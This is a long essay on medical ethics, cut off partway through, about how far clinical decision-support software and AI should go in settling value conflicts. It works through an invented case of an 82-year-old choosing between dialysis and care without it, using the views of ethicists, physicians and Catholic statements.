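# Clinical Decision Support and Human Deliberation: Where Automation Should Stop in Medical Ethics

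## What clinical decision support does and where values enter a medical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information, predictions or recommendations about a particular case, for use in a medical decision. A warning that a patient is allergic to a drug counts, but a textbook on a screen does not, because it isn't about a particular case. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a slightly broader definition that includes any system designed to improve decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

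Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, separates tools that enhance what a clinician can already do, such as a monitor that plots vital signs to make trends easier to see, from tools that take over part of the work and leave the clinician to check the result. Most arguments about the ethics of decision support concern the second kind. They are hardest when the decision involves a value conflict, as when a patient wants both a longer life and a comfortable one but cannot fully have both. More data will show her what she would give up with each option, but it is much less clear that data can show which loss she should accept.

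### From rules to agents

The first systems ran on rules that people had written. With MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s, a physician typed in the history, vital signs and laboratory results, and the program checked them against about 600 rules to arrive at a diagnosis, according to the trade magazine HealthTech (2022). The rules in everyday use are much simpler. For example, a warning appears if a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, and a reminder appears if nobody has ordered anything to prevent blood clots in a patient with a new hip. A 2009 federal law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records, and by 2017 more than 90% of US hospitals had records with some decision support, according to AHRQ. Checks at the moment of ordering reliably prevent prescribing errors, but they may not lower the total number of patients whom drugs harm,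 because errors also happen at other stages and clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

Machine-learned risk scores came next. Developers give a program many past records and each patient's outcome, and the program fits a formula that converts a new record into a probability, such as an 18% chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. Someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and lowering it reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The US government's health-IT office, ONC, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals that used it, about nine in ten used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments.

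Language models, the programs behind chatbots, added the ability to read and write ordinary text. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Most of this use has little to do with making decisions. According to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), 39% of the nearly 1,700 doctors in the survey use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise charts, and only 17% to help with a diagnosis. O'Reilly also reports an estimate from OpenEvidence, a medical AI platform, that 40% of US doctors use its tool every day. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which only 39% use any AI to keep up with research.

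The newest systems prepare the clinician's next step. In February 2026 Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, launched a tool that records conversations during visits, drafts the clinician's notes and queues up orders, according to its *Real Results Right Now* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that by August more than 300 health systems were using Epic's automatic summaries of patient records, and nearly 60 organisations had a feature that shows how similar patients fared on each available treatment. About twenty more were still validating Curiosity, a model that generates a patient's likely future course, visit by visit, which Epic plans to build into its records in March 2027. Epic's competitor Oracle (2026) also announced an agent in August that picks relevant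 facts out of the chart. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of which features hospitals have enabled than of how well those features work.

In all of these uses a clinician still signs off, but Utah has begun to let software renew some prescriptions without one. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a company whose AI asks the patient a few questions for a $4 fee. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the software to drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances and any change of treatment. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the list covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250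 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software renews prescriptions without physician review unless its rules require a clinician.

It has made little progress along that path. About three months in, a practitioner was still authorising every request, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made up to September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah has nevertheless added pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

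Delegation means letting another person or a system settle a question, so that their answer stands unless someone intervenes. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that delegation begins when a system can act without a person authorising the action in that particular case. Few systems do this, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments of clinical agents as still substantially under human supervision.

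### An invented case: dialysis at 82

This case is an invention, and its numbers are stipulations, not findings from kidney research.

An 82-year-old woman's kidneys are failing. If she starts dialysis, a machine will clean her blood at a centre three days a week, and she will live about two years. If she instead chooses medicines and home visits to control her symptoms, she will live about one year, nearly all of it at home. Her daughter thinks she should start dialysis, but her doctor disagrees. The patient has told her daughter that she is not ready to die, and has told her doctor that she does not want to spend her remaining time in a clinic. She meant both statements, but she has not written down her wishes.

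In one version of the case, she can still decide for herself. In the other, an infection has left her too confused to decide, the choice cannot wait, and her daughter speaks for her.

### Six parts of a decision

"The decision" about dialysis is really several jobs, and different people (or programs) can do them.

| Part of the decision | In the dialysis case |
|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Her kidney function and other illnesses; how she lives now; what she has said she wants |
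| Predicting outcomes | About two years with dialysis and one without; days in hospital on each path |
| Deciding what matters and how much | What a second year is worth to her, set against days at home |
| Choosing | Dialysis, or care without it |
| Carrying out | Surgery to prepare a vein and a place at the centre, or prescriptions and home visits |
| Answering for the result | Explaining the choice to the family afterwards, and taking the blame if it was a bad one |

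Software already does much of the fact-gathering, such as summarizing patient records. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* lists monitoring laboratory values and noticing missing tests among the low-risk jobs that an agent in kidney care could do automatically. But a record does not hold all the facts, and it probably leaves out things like what the patient said to her daughter at home.

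Prediction is the most common use of machine learning in hospitals, and a forecast can mislead even when the data behind it are correct. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both patients the same score, though one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. Models that track patients over time should do better, but Sokol et al. complain that developers rarely build them.

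Deciding what matters is a separate task from forecasting, as the invented case shows. Suppose the two years on dialysis (728 days) include 312 days at the centre and another 50 in hospital, while the one year without dialysis (364 days) includes 14 in hospital. Dialysis gives far more days alive, 728 to 364, but only slightly more days free of treatment, 366 to 350. If each session also takes away a tenth of a day through exhaustion, care without dialysis gives more good days, 350 to about 335. The forecast is the same in all three comparisons, and the results differ only because of which days are counted and how much. None of the hospital products above officially makes this judgment, although a general chatbot will give an answer to anyone who asks.

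The choice also formally stays with people. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that clinicians should be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Sokol and colleagues doubt that much of this software really supports decisions. They call "decision support" a misnomer for tools that give users a finished conclusion, which then competes with their own judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that a system that formally only advises can still determine which options appear, how they rank and who is eligible. For example, a program that put dialysis at the top of the screen and care without it under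 "other" would influence the choice before the patient entered the room.

Some tools also help carry out decisions. Epic's prepares orders, and Doctronic's can complete a prescription renewal within its limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* assigns a higher level of agency to placing an order unaided than to drafting orders for approval, and recommends human review before any step that is hard to reverse. Letting someone die of kidney failure is irreversible, while renewing a blood-pressure drug is fairly easy to reverse.

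Nonalgorithmic points out that a physician who wrongly renews a drug is responsible, as a named person with a licence and a malpractice insurer. Software has neither a licence nor an insurer, and is not accountable for the result.

### How medicine handles the value-laden part

Hospitals handled disagreements like the one between the daughter and the doctor long before this software existed, and they have a fairly settled vocabulary for them.

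The most widely taught framework is the four principles of the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who first published them in 1979. Respect for autonomy means supporting people's own informed choices. Beneficence means doing the patient good, non-maleficence means not harming her, and justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank the principles. Each is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case, so someone has to weigh them. The daughter can appeal to beneficence (a second year of life) and the doctor to non-maleficence (hundreds of days of burdensome treatment), and both are using the framework correctly.

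Shared decision-making grew out of dissatisfaction with two simpler arrangements. Under paternalism, the doctor decided. Under the "fact-provider" model, the doctor supplies neutral information and the patient chooses by her own values, as the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe describes in the Blog of the APA's *What is Clinical Medicine?* Critics replied that doctors cannot avoid making value judgments, and that patients do not always have fixed values to choose by. In shared decision-making, the doctor and patient choose together. The doctor brings medical knowledge, and the patient brings her aims and values, some of which she may only work out in the conversation. The physician Timothy Quill wrote about his patient Diane, who had leukaemia and a 25% chance of survival, and who declined treatment. Quill had watched her overcome alcoholism and depression and expected her to change her mind. They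 discussed it several times, and he gradually came to think her decision was right for her.

All of this presupposes decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to oneself, reason about the options and communicate a choice. Clinicians assess capacity separately for each decision, so a patient may be able to choose her lunch or name the person she trusts but be unable to decide about dialysis. Capacity can also come and go with an infection or a drug. A choice the doctor considers foolish does not by itself show that the patient lacks capacity.

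An advance directive is a document that a person prepares while she has capacity, for use if she loses it. She can state which treatments she would want or refuse, appoint someone to decide for her, or both. Written instructions often don't fit the eventual decision, because few people foresee the exact choice they will face. For example, "No machines if there is no hope" would not settle the dialysis case, because dialysis offers another year.

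A surrogate is the person who decides when the patient cannot. The patient may have appointed one; otherwise local law usually ranks the relatives, and a spouse and then adult children tend to come first. The surrogate's first task is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. In the second version of the case, the daughter should therefore set aside her own belief in dialysis and ask what her mother would have chosen. That is hard for a daughter, particularly when her mother said different things to different people. If nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

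If the daughter and the doctor still cannot agree, either can usually ask for help from the hospital's clinical ethics committee, which typically includes doctors, nurses, a social worker or chaplain, and often someone from outside the hospital. Its members check the facts, establish who has the authority to decide, listen to everyone involved and say which options they find ethically acceptable. In most places their advice is not binding. Quite often the dispute turns out to be a misunderstanding about the prognosis and ends once that is cleared up. That would not happen in the invented case, because everyone already accepts the prognosis.

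### Four positions and the questions between them

People who have thought about how much of such a decision software should take over hold, broadly, one of four positions:

- Value conflicts belong to the person whose life it is, and she cannot delegate them to a machine.
- A machine may advise on ethical questions, somewhat as an ethics committee does, provided that people decide.
- A machine may speak for a patient who has lost capacity, by predicting what she would have chosen.
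- People may hand over some decisions entirely once a system makes them better than people do.

Their holders disagree on four questions:

- Can a system supply the facts and forecasts for a decision without also supplying values?
- Do ethical dilemmas have right answers that a machine could find?
- Do people who keep the final say, meaning the formal power to accept or reject a recommendation, still deliberate, in the sense of weighing the reasons and reaching a judgment they can explain?
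- Who answers for a decision that a system has made or shaped, and what does the law require of them?

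## The view that value conflicts belong to the person and cannot be delegated

People who hold this view usually don't object to software that reads scans or forecasts survival, but they do object when it decides how much the predicted outcome is worth to a patient. In the dialysis case, they would let a program estimate how long the woman will live with and without dialysis, but not let it conclude that the second year justifies the days at the centre.

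Hospital executives, doctors, philosophers and the Vatican have all defended some version of this view. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which parts of healthcare are off limits to AI?* quotes Joe Depa, the chief data and AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, who thinks that patients and their caregivers or relatives should make the "ultimate decision" about care, in consultation with a physician. In a joint statement, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and an international federation of Catholic doctors insist that treatment decisions, and the responsibility for them, "must always remain with the human person" (PAV and FIAMC, 2025). Unlike Depa's view, this could refer to either the patient or the doctor. It probably means the doctor, since the sentence comes from a passage about keeping AI subordinate to the physician's reasoning. In the dialysis case, the patient and doctor may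 well disagree.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some medical decisions involve a value conflict, and no forecast settles it, however accurate.
2. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each of the things at stake matters.
3. Only the person who will live with the outcome may set those weights (the authority claim).
4. A moral judgment that someone takes over from elsewhere is not her own (the judgment claim).
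5. Only someone with a stake in the outcome can own the decision (the accountability claim).
6. A decision-support system won't live with the outcome, its answers come from outside the person who has to judge, and it has no stake.
7. So a system may inform a decision about a value conflict, but it may not settle one.

The authority, judgment and accountability claims don't depend on one another. Any of them, combined with step 6, gives some version of the conclusion, which is probably why people so often run them together. (Anyone who thinks that ethical dilemmas have discoverable right answers will also want to replace "decide" in step 2 with "find out".)

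A commentary of October 2026 shows how easily the claims are confused. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must go on taking responsibility for treatment decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) ends its account of their argument by noting that the patient, not the computer, has to live with the consequences. That is true, but it is a reason to give authority to the patient rather than the doctor, who doesn't live with the consequences either, at least not in the way a patient on dialysis three days a week does.

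### Who may set the weights

The authority claim rests on who bears the outcome, and it doesn't require the patient to be a good judge of her own future. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods over ordinary days. The two groups were about equally happy, although the healthy people expected the patients to be much less so. A program might therefore predict the woman's mood on dialysis better than she can. Her doctor should tell her about that prediction, but under the authority claim the decision remains hers. Her right to make it never depended on how well she could predict her mood, so no improvement in the software counts against the claim.

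This view has difficulty with the many patients who say "you decide, doctor". Wendy Levinson and colleagues, in *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*, analysed a 2002 survey of 2,765 American adults. Nearly all (96%) wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. A good doctor would probably first ask such a patient what she dreads most about the coming months, tell her what he would suggest and why, and make clear that she can change her mind. But if she still wants him to choose, hardly anyone thinks he wrongs her by doing so, even though she has fully delegated the decision.

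If a patient may let her doctor decide how much each of her values counts, her authority over that decision can't by itself explain why she may not let a program make it. A defender could reply that some powers can't be transferred, as a citizen can't give her vote to a neighbour. But the defender then needs a reason that rules out the program and not the doctor, and the patient will live with the outcome in both cases. So her authority seems to require only that nobody put a system in charge of weighing her life against her comfort without her consent. That is still a substantial restriction, because a hospital that installs software with a built-in ranking of treatments usually hasn't asked her.

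Advance directives fit the authority claim fairly well. A woman who writes "no dialysis if I can no longer recognise my family" has decided for herself how to weigh her values, and the doctors who follow her instruction are carrying out her decision. But Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a woman with dementia who plainly enjoys her days, although before her illness she asked for no life-prolonging treatment. Dworkin would follow the earlier instruction, and Dresser would protect the interests the woman has now. The authority claim doesn't settle their dispute, because the same woman wrote the directive and will live with the outcome.

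Surrogates are harder to reconcile with this view. Under substituted judgment, authority stays with the mother, because the daughter only applies her mother's weights. But many patients want to give their surrogates more freedom than that. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 dialysis patients, asking them to imagine having advanced dementia and to say how much freedom their surrogates should have to override their written wishes. While 39% would allow none, 31% would allow complete freedom. Patients in the latter group trusted a relative to decide for them, rather than asking the relative to work out what they would have said.

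An argument for forbidding delegation to machines even when the patient agrees to it needs a claim that the patient cannot waive. Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers on 30 October 2026 that "certain decisions must never be delegated", in the English wording given by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. This appears to be such a claim, but he was speaking mostly about security. In the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) illustrated the point with lists of suspects and border-control databases, then turned immediately to autonomous weapons. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, likewise treated the remarks as an intervention in the arms negotiations in Geneva.

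The standard he set is also weaker than the slogan. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight. People can delegate decisions to a system and still oversee it. Utah's prescription software would work this way once it reached the stage where physicians review renewals only after the software has issued them. The speech is therefore weak support for a ban in medicine. The statement by PAV and FIAMC, which is about medicine, is better evidence of what Catholic institutions want from hospitals.

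### Whether a borrowed moral judgment is one's own

If a friend who knows about fungi says a mushroom is poisonous, it makes sense to believe her. It seems odder to take her word that eating meat is wrong while having no idea why. Philosophers call taking someone's word on a moral question "moral deference". In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath pointed out that this seems odd even when the person who defers already has all the relevant facts.

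Alison Hills explained the oddness in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, published the same year. Hills argued that a person can learn a moral truth from someone else without understanding it. Understanding includes being able to say why the view is right and to work out what to do when the case changes a little. Suppose a program tells the daughter that care without dialysis is the right choice, and she accepts this. The next day a nurse mentions a smaller machine that her mother could use at home. The daughter can't tell whether this changes the right choice, because she doesn't know whether the program's recommendation depended on the travel, the exhaustion or something else.

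An older argument for a similar conclusion rests on practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no machine can have it, because exercising it is not a matter of following rules or generalising. That would rule out both MYCIN, with its 600 handwritten rules, and models that learn from millions of records. But Groff and Symons take this to be true of practical wisdom by definition. If experienced doctors generalise from their past patients, they may not have practical wisdom in this sense either.

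Torrecilla Pinero gave the most sweeping version of this view in 2026, arguing that moral judgment is "constitutively personal and therefore non-delegable". The argument starts from five axioms, including that persons differ in kind from things, that nothing simpler can replace practical wisdom, and that bearing responsibility is part of what makes someone a person. Torrecilla Pinero accepts that software may assist and even enlarge a person's deliberation, but holds that delegation "dissolves the very subject who judges". The legal scholar Ramos-Zaga also concludes that moral judgment is exclusively human and that the law should limit what people delegate to algorithms.

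Taken literally, Torrecilla Pinero's claim is too strong. If moral judgment can't be delegated because it is personal, it can't be delegated to another person either, and telling a doctor "you decide" would be as bad as asking a chatbot. The axiom about persons and things does separate the doctor from the chatbot, but then the objection is to things acting as judges, and it has little to do with whether a borrowed judgment can be one's own.

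In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that someone who is unsure what is right should defer to an adviser she knows is more likely to get it right. If she relies on her own judgment anyway, she accepts a higher risk of wronging somebody. Insisting on working it out for herself would put her own moral achievement ahead of the people she might harm. Enoch grants that something is regrettable about having to defer. The Objective's *Towards AI-Assisted Morality* (2025) makes a blunter case for outside help. It argues that human moral instincts evolved in small groups under scarcity and poorly suit large societies full of strangers and machines.

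Enoch's argument applies more strongly to the daughter and the doctor in the dialysis case than to the patient. The daughter and the doctor are deciding about someone else's life, and a mistake would wrong her, so they have a real reason to defer to a better judge if they can find one. The patient is mainly deciding about her own life. If she weighs things badly, she may regret it, but she doesn't wrong anyone, and she can reasonably prefer a choice she understands to a slightly better one that she doesn't.

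A person facing a value conflict also needs a way to identify the better judge. The friend earned her reputation on mushrooms because people who ignored her became ill, but value conflicts don't produce comparable evidence. If the woman dies at home after eleven months, her death doesn't show whether a second year on dialysis would have been worth more to her. Enoch's argument depends on the person having good grounds to trust the adviser, and it is hard to see what would count as a program's track record on such questions.

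An ethics committee normally explains its advice, and the family can argue with the explanation. If the daughter comes to see the committee's point, the judgment is hers, even though she would never have reached it alone. It isn't hers if she follows the committee only because its members are experts, and Hills's complaint then applies in full. The same test works for a program, because the judgment claim counts against any answer that comes without reasons, or with reasons that nobody examines, whatever its source. Whether busy people do examine a system's reasons is an empirical question. Even when they don't, the claim identifies a loss rather than a wrong, and an exhausted daughter may be entitled to accept that loss.

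Another worry is that deferring to automated systems for years harms the people who do it. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), a paper in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, describes Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman's version of this argument. For Aristotle, living well partly consists in exercising reason, and people acquire practical wisdom only by using it. A system that takes over everyday judgments about hiring, lending or treatment would therefore deprive people of part of a good life, even if its decisions were fairer than theirs. According to Epocrates, a recent position paper from the American College of Physicians raises a more practical concern. It treats loss of skill as an ethical problem because automated systems will sometimes err, and a doctor who is out of practice won't catch the error.

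Yang thinks the fear that people will stop deliberating is exaggerated. Aristotle held people responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Yang argues that an advanced machine might meet the first condition, since it could deliberate about means and revise its plans. It would fail the second, because knowing what one is doing includes perceiving what matters morally, and fear, shame and pity are part of that perception. Yang concludes that a machine without such feelings can't be responsible, so people can't transfer responsibility to it and therefore have a reason to keep deliberating. The last step is weak. Responsibility gives a doctor a reason to think about a decision, but with forty other patients he may not do so, just as many people sign documents they are responsible for without reading them.

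### Who can own the decision

Parsons and Rodman begin by conceding that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and electronic records. But diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, as Parsons had written a few months earlier in *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026). The other half is deciding what to do about it. Doctors must choose which risks a particular patient should accept, and Parsons and Rodman don't think this choice has a "correct" answer. Many patients have several illnesses at once, live in circumstances that the trials didn't cover, or want something that the trials didn't measure. Departing from the textbook is therefore often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

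They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". According to UVA Research News, they say this role requires the clinician to still reason about the decision and to have a stake in how it turns out. They argue that a doctor who knows she will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

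Sarah Hull, a cardiologist and clinical ethicist at Yale, makes a related argument about moral agency. According to JAMA's summary, an essay she co-wrote for *JAMA Cardiology* holds that medicine is a moral as well as a technical endeavour and that a robot has no moral agency. ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, reports her conclusion that no task requiring moral agency should go to an AI. She counts breaking bad news among the tasks that need human empathy, and observes that a clinician may lie awake over a difficult decision while an AI remains indifferent.

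If the doctor's sleepless night matters only because it leads the doctor to recheck the chart, a program could do that more often. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends human judgment on grounds that don't depend on better results. Susienka supposes that an AI consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts, and argues that something is still missing when it decides. On this view, a patient facing a life-altering decision deserves to have it made by someone who grasps what it means for her life in particular. Susienka calls this recognition respect, following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, and says that it requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, even when the decision is right. A doctor can do this by considering a program's output and endorsing it for this patient, but not by merely reporting it.

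This also explains some objections that the authority claim can't. Susienka mentions patients refused coverage for a life-saving treatment, and Torrecilla Pinero uses AI-steered coverage decisions as a test case. A patient has never had the power to decide what her insurer pays for, so an insurer that automates its refusals takes no authority from her. She can still reasonably complain that nobody looked at her case. But Susienka overstates the point by arguing that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". Doctors rely on probabilities all the time, and a doctor who refused to would badly serve an 82-year-old who wants to know how long she has.

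The requirement of a stake is the weakest part of the accountability claim. A doctor's stake is his reputation, his licence and his peace of mind, which are different from the patient's two years. Fear of a complaint can push him towards treatment that the patient doesn't much want, and in the dialysis case he would probably find it easier to defend starting than not starting. His stake does make him weigh the options differently from a system without one, but not always in her favour. Elsewhere a stake can disqualify the decision-maker, as when a judge who has one must step aside. Members of an ethics committee have almost no stake, and people don't generally consider their advice worse for it.

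Answerability survives these objections better. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), defines accountability as being able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, where necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. A night-shift doctor who will never see the patient again can meet that standard. But Walton argues in *The Decision No One Authored* that someone can have the power to override a system, and answer for the result, without ever judging the values the decision depends on. Suppose a program ranks dialysis first because it counts days alive and ignores days at home. The doctor who signs the order will answer for it, but may never have noticed that there was a choice about what to count.

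Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, disputes the assumption that somebody should always bear the burden of a choice. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the psychological consequences. Passing it to a machine could be less harmful, since no other person has to suffer for it. The daughter may spend years wondering whether she let her mother die too soon. Danaher's argument gives her a respectable reason to want something else to decide, which Hull and Susienka don't really address. The argument gives the doctor a weaker reason, because patients and the public expect his profession to accept that burden.

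The authority claim and the accountability claim also protect different people. A Council of Europe report on AI in healthcare lists patients' autonomy and professional standards as separate principles, drawn from different articles of the Oviedo Convention, the European treaty on human rights and biomedicine. The authority claim belongs with autonomy and protects the patient from everyone, including her doctor. The accountability claim belongs with professional standards and secures a place for the clinician. The old paternalist doctor satisfied the accountability claim completely without asking the patient, because he reasoned about the case, cared how it turned out and answered for the result.

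Clinicians are the main proponents of this view, which is no accident, since their profession has an obvious interest in concluding that its members are indispensable. Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026) describes "five enduring responsibilities" that the American Medical Association has drawn up for physicians. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI cannot bear a clinician's responsibilities and proposes five requirements for its use. Two of these are the primacy of clinical judgment and clinical authority over diagnostic tools, and only one of the five, transparency, mentions patients. The claim may still be true, and patients do benefit from having a doctor who takes responsibility, but the argument deserves the same scrutiny as any conclusion that favors the people drawing it.

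### What a human delegate has that a system lacks

People already delegate value conflicts to doctors and surrogates, so a ban that applies only to machines must rest on some difference between machines and these human delegates. There are several possible differences, but most would also rule out at least some of the people whom medicine accepts in this role.

Knowledge of the patient is the most natural reason for having a person, rather than a system, decide on her behalf. A daughter knows what her mother was like before she became ill. A nurse may notice things that nobody asked her to record. *AI Is Changing Nursing Fast*, a report on an essay about nurses' moral agency, gives the example of a patient who would like a blanket that reminds her of home. But a court-appointed guardian may never have met the patient, and thirty years of her letters might give a system more knowledge of her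 than he has.

Feeling and shared vulnerability are harder for a machine to match. In his October address, Leo XIV quoted his own encyclical, which says that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy and pain, and do not know love or responsibility from the inside. Susienka adds that even a machine capable of moral responsibility would lack the obligations that people have to one another as patient and doctor or as fellow citizens. The guardian does share the patient's vulnerability, since he too will be ill one day. It remains unclear how much feeling and shared vulnerability should matter when a patient says they don't matter to her, and some people would prefer a delegate who isn't frightened of death.

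A woman who names her daughter as surrogate can also be telling her daughter that she trusts her, and the 31% of Sehgal's patients who allowed their surrogates complete freedom were probably doing the same. Naming a program would not convey trust to anyone. This gives patients a reason to choose people, but it is far from enough to justify stopping them from choosing a program.

The most important difference at present seems to be who is behind the delegate. In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that the moral outlook of whoever runs AI could become its "invisible infrastructure". A woman who appoints her daughter knows whom she has appointed. If she lets a chatbot weigh her second year against her days at home, the weights come from a company's training decisions, so she has in effect delegated to strangers. She hasn't seen the weights, the company may change them in the next update, and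 they will also apply to thousands of other patients. A daughter can have hidden motives as well (an inheritance, or a wish not to drive to the centre three times a week), but the doctor can ask her about them.

That difference is serious, but it comes from how companies build and sell the systems, which could change. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* makes roughly this argument about AI in general, treating ethical failures in delegating moral authority to machines as failures of governance that come from human design choices and poor accountability. If so, the remedy would be to publish the weights, let the patient set them and name somebody who answers for the result. Defenders of the non-delegation view would welcome these changes and still say that no machine should decide. But they would then be relying on feeling and recognition, and would have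 to explain why a patient should not be allowed to do without them.

### What each claim allows in the dialysis case

| Claim | Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The doctor, the daughter or a program decides, without the patient's agreement, what a second year is worth to her | She hears any forecast she likes; she tells the doctor to choose; she asks a chatbot and does as it suggests |
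| Judgment | The patient or daughter adopts an answer without grasping the reasons for it, and treats it as her own judgment | She takes advice from anyone or anything, provided that she weighs the reasons and accepts them |
| Accountability | Dialysis starts, or does not start, without a clinician who has reasoned about it and will answer for it | The clinician follows a program's recommendation after thinking it through; taken alone, he also overrules the patient |

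While the patient has capacity, the claims conflict most sharply if she comes in with a chatbot's answer. Suppose she has described her situation to it, it has recommended care without dialysis, and she wants to follow the recommendation because "it's read more than any of you". On the authority claim, her choice is valid because she made it freely and it is her life. On the judgment claim, she has made a choice without making a judgment. On the accountability claim, the doctor can't simply record her answer, because he will be responsible for what follows. He should ask what she thinks of the chatbot's reasons. If she says she does want to spend the time at home with her daughter, the problem is mostly resolved. If she has no view about the reasons and still wants to follow the recommendation, he should try again on another day, but he has no good ground for putting her on dialysis against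 her will.

Once the infection has left the mother confused, she can't set the weights or authorize anyone else to. The authority claim then requires the daughter to use substituted judgment. She may consult a program that estimates what her mother would have wanted, as long as she treats the estimate as evidence about her mother. The judgment claim now applies to the daughter, who has a reason to defer that her mother lacked, because her mistake would affect someone else. The accountability claim requires the doctor to think the case through even if the daughter and the program agree, but it doesn't settle what he should do if he still thinks they are wrong.

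## The view that a machine may advise on ethical questions while people decide

Supporters of this view agree that people should settle value conflicts, but think a program can usefully recommend an answer, as an ethics committee does. In the dialysis case, the daughter and the doctor could consult the program on a Sunday night, when no committee would meet.

The need for machine advice is real. Meier (2026) points out in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that ethics committees take a lot of work and sometimes respond slowly. Byrnes and Robinson (2025) oppose using machines this way in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, but they expect it to attract rural and underfunded hospitals because software costs less than trained ethicists.

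The most fully developed attempt is METHAD, a "medical ethics advisor" that a team at the Technical University of Munich published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The team tested the program only on written cases. IEAI's *METHAD*, a page from the Munich institute that funded the work, lists the project as finished. The program is still worth studying because anyone can see where each value enters it, which is much harder with a chatbot.

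### How METHAD turns a case into a number

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described an earlier program that handled one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help and the staff must either accept the refusal or challenge it. The program weighed three duties, which allowed only 18 possible cases, and four of these were enough to produce a rule that covered the rest. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues wanted a program that could handle many kinds of dilemma, from abortion to withdrawing life support.

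METHAD's designers built it on Beauchamp and Childress's principles because the same few factors recur in every type of case and can be expressed as numbers. For each case, a user enters 20 numbers as input to a "fuzzy cognitive map", a small network whose nodes each stand for something the designers have named, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections, each with a positive or negative weight. For example, more capacity raises the value of the autonomy node, and a loss of quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node.

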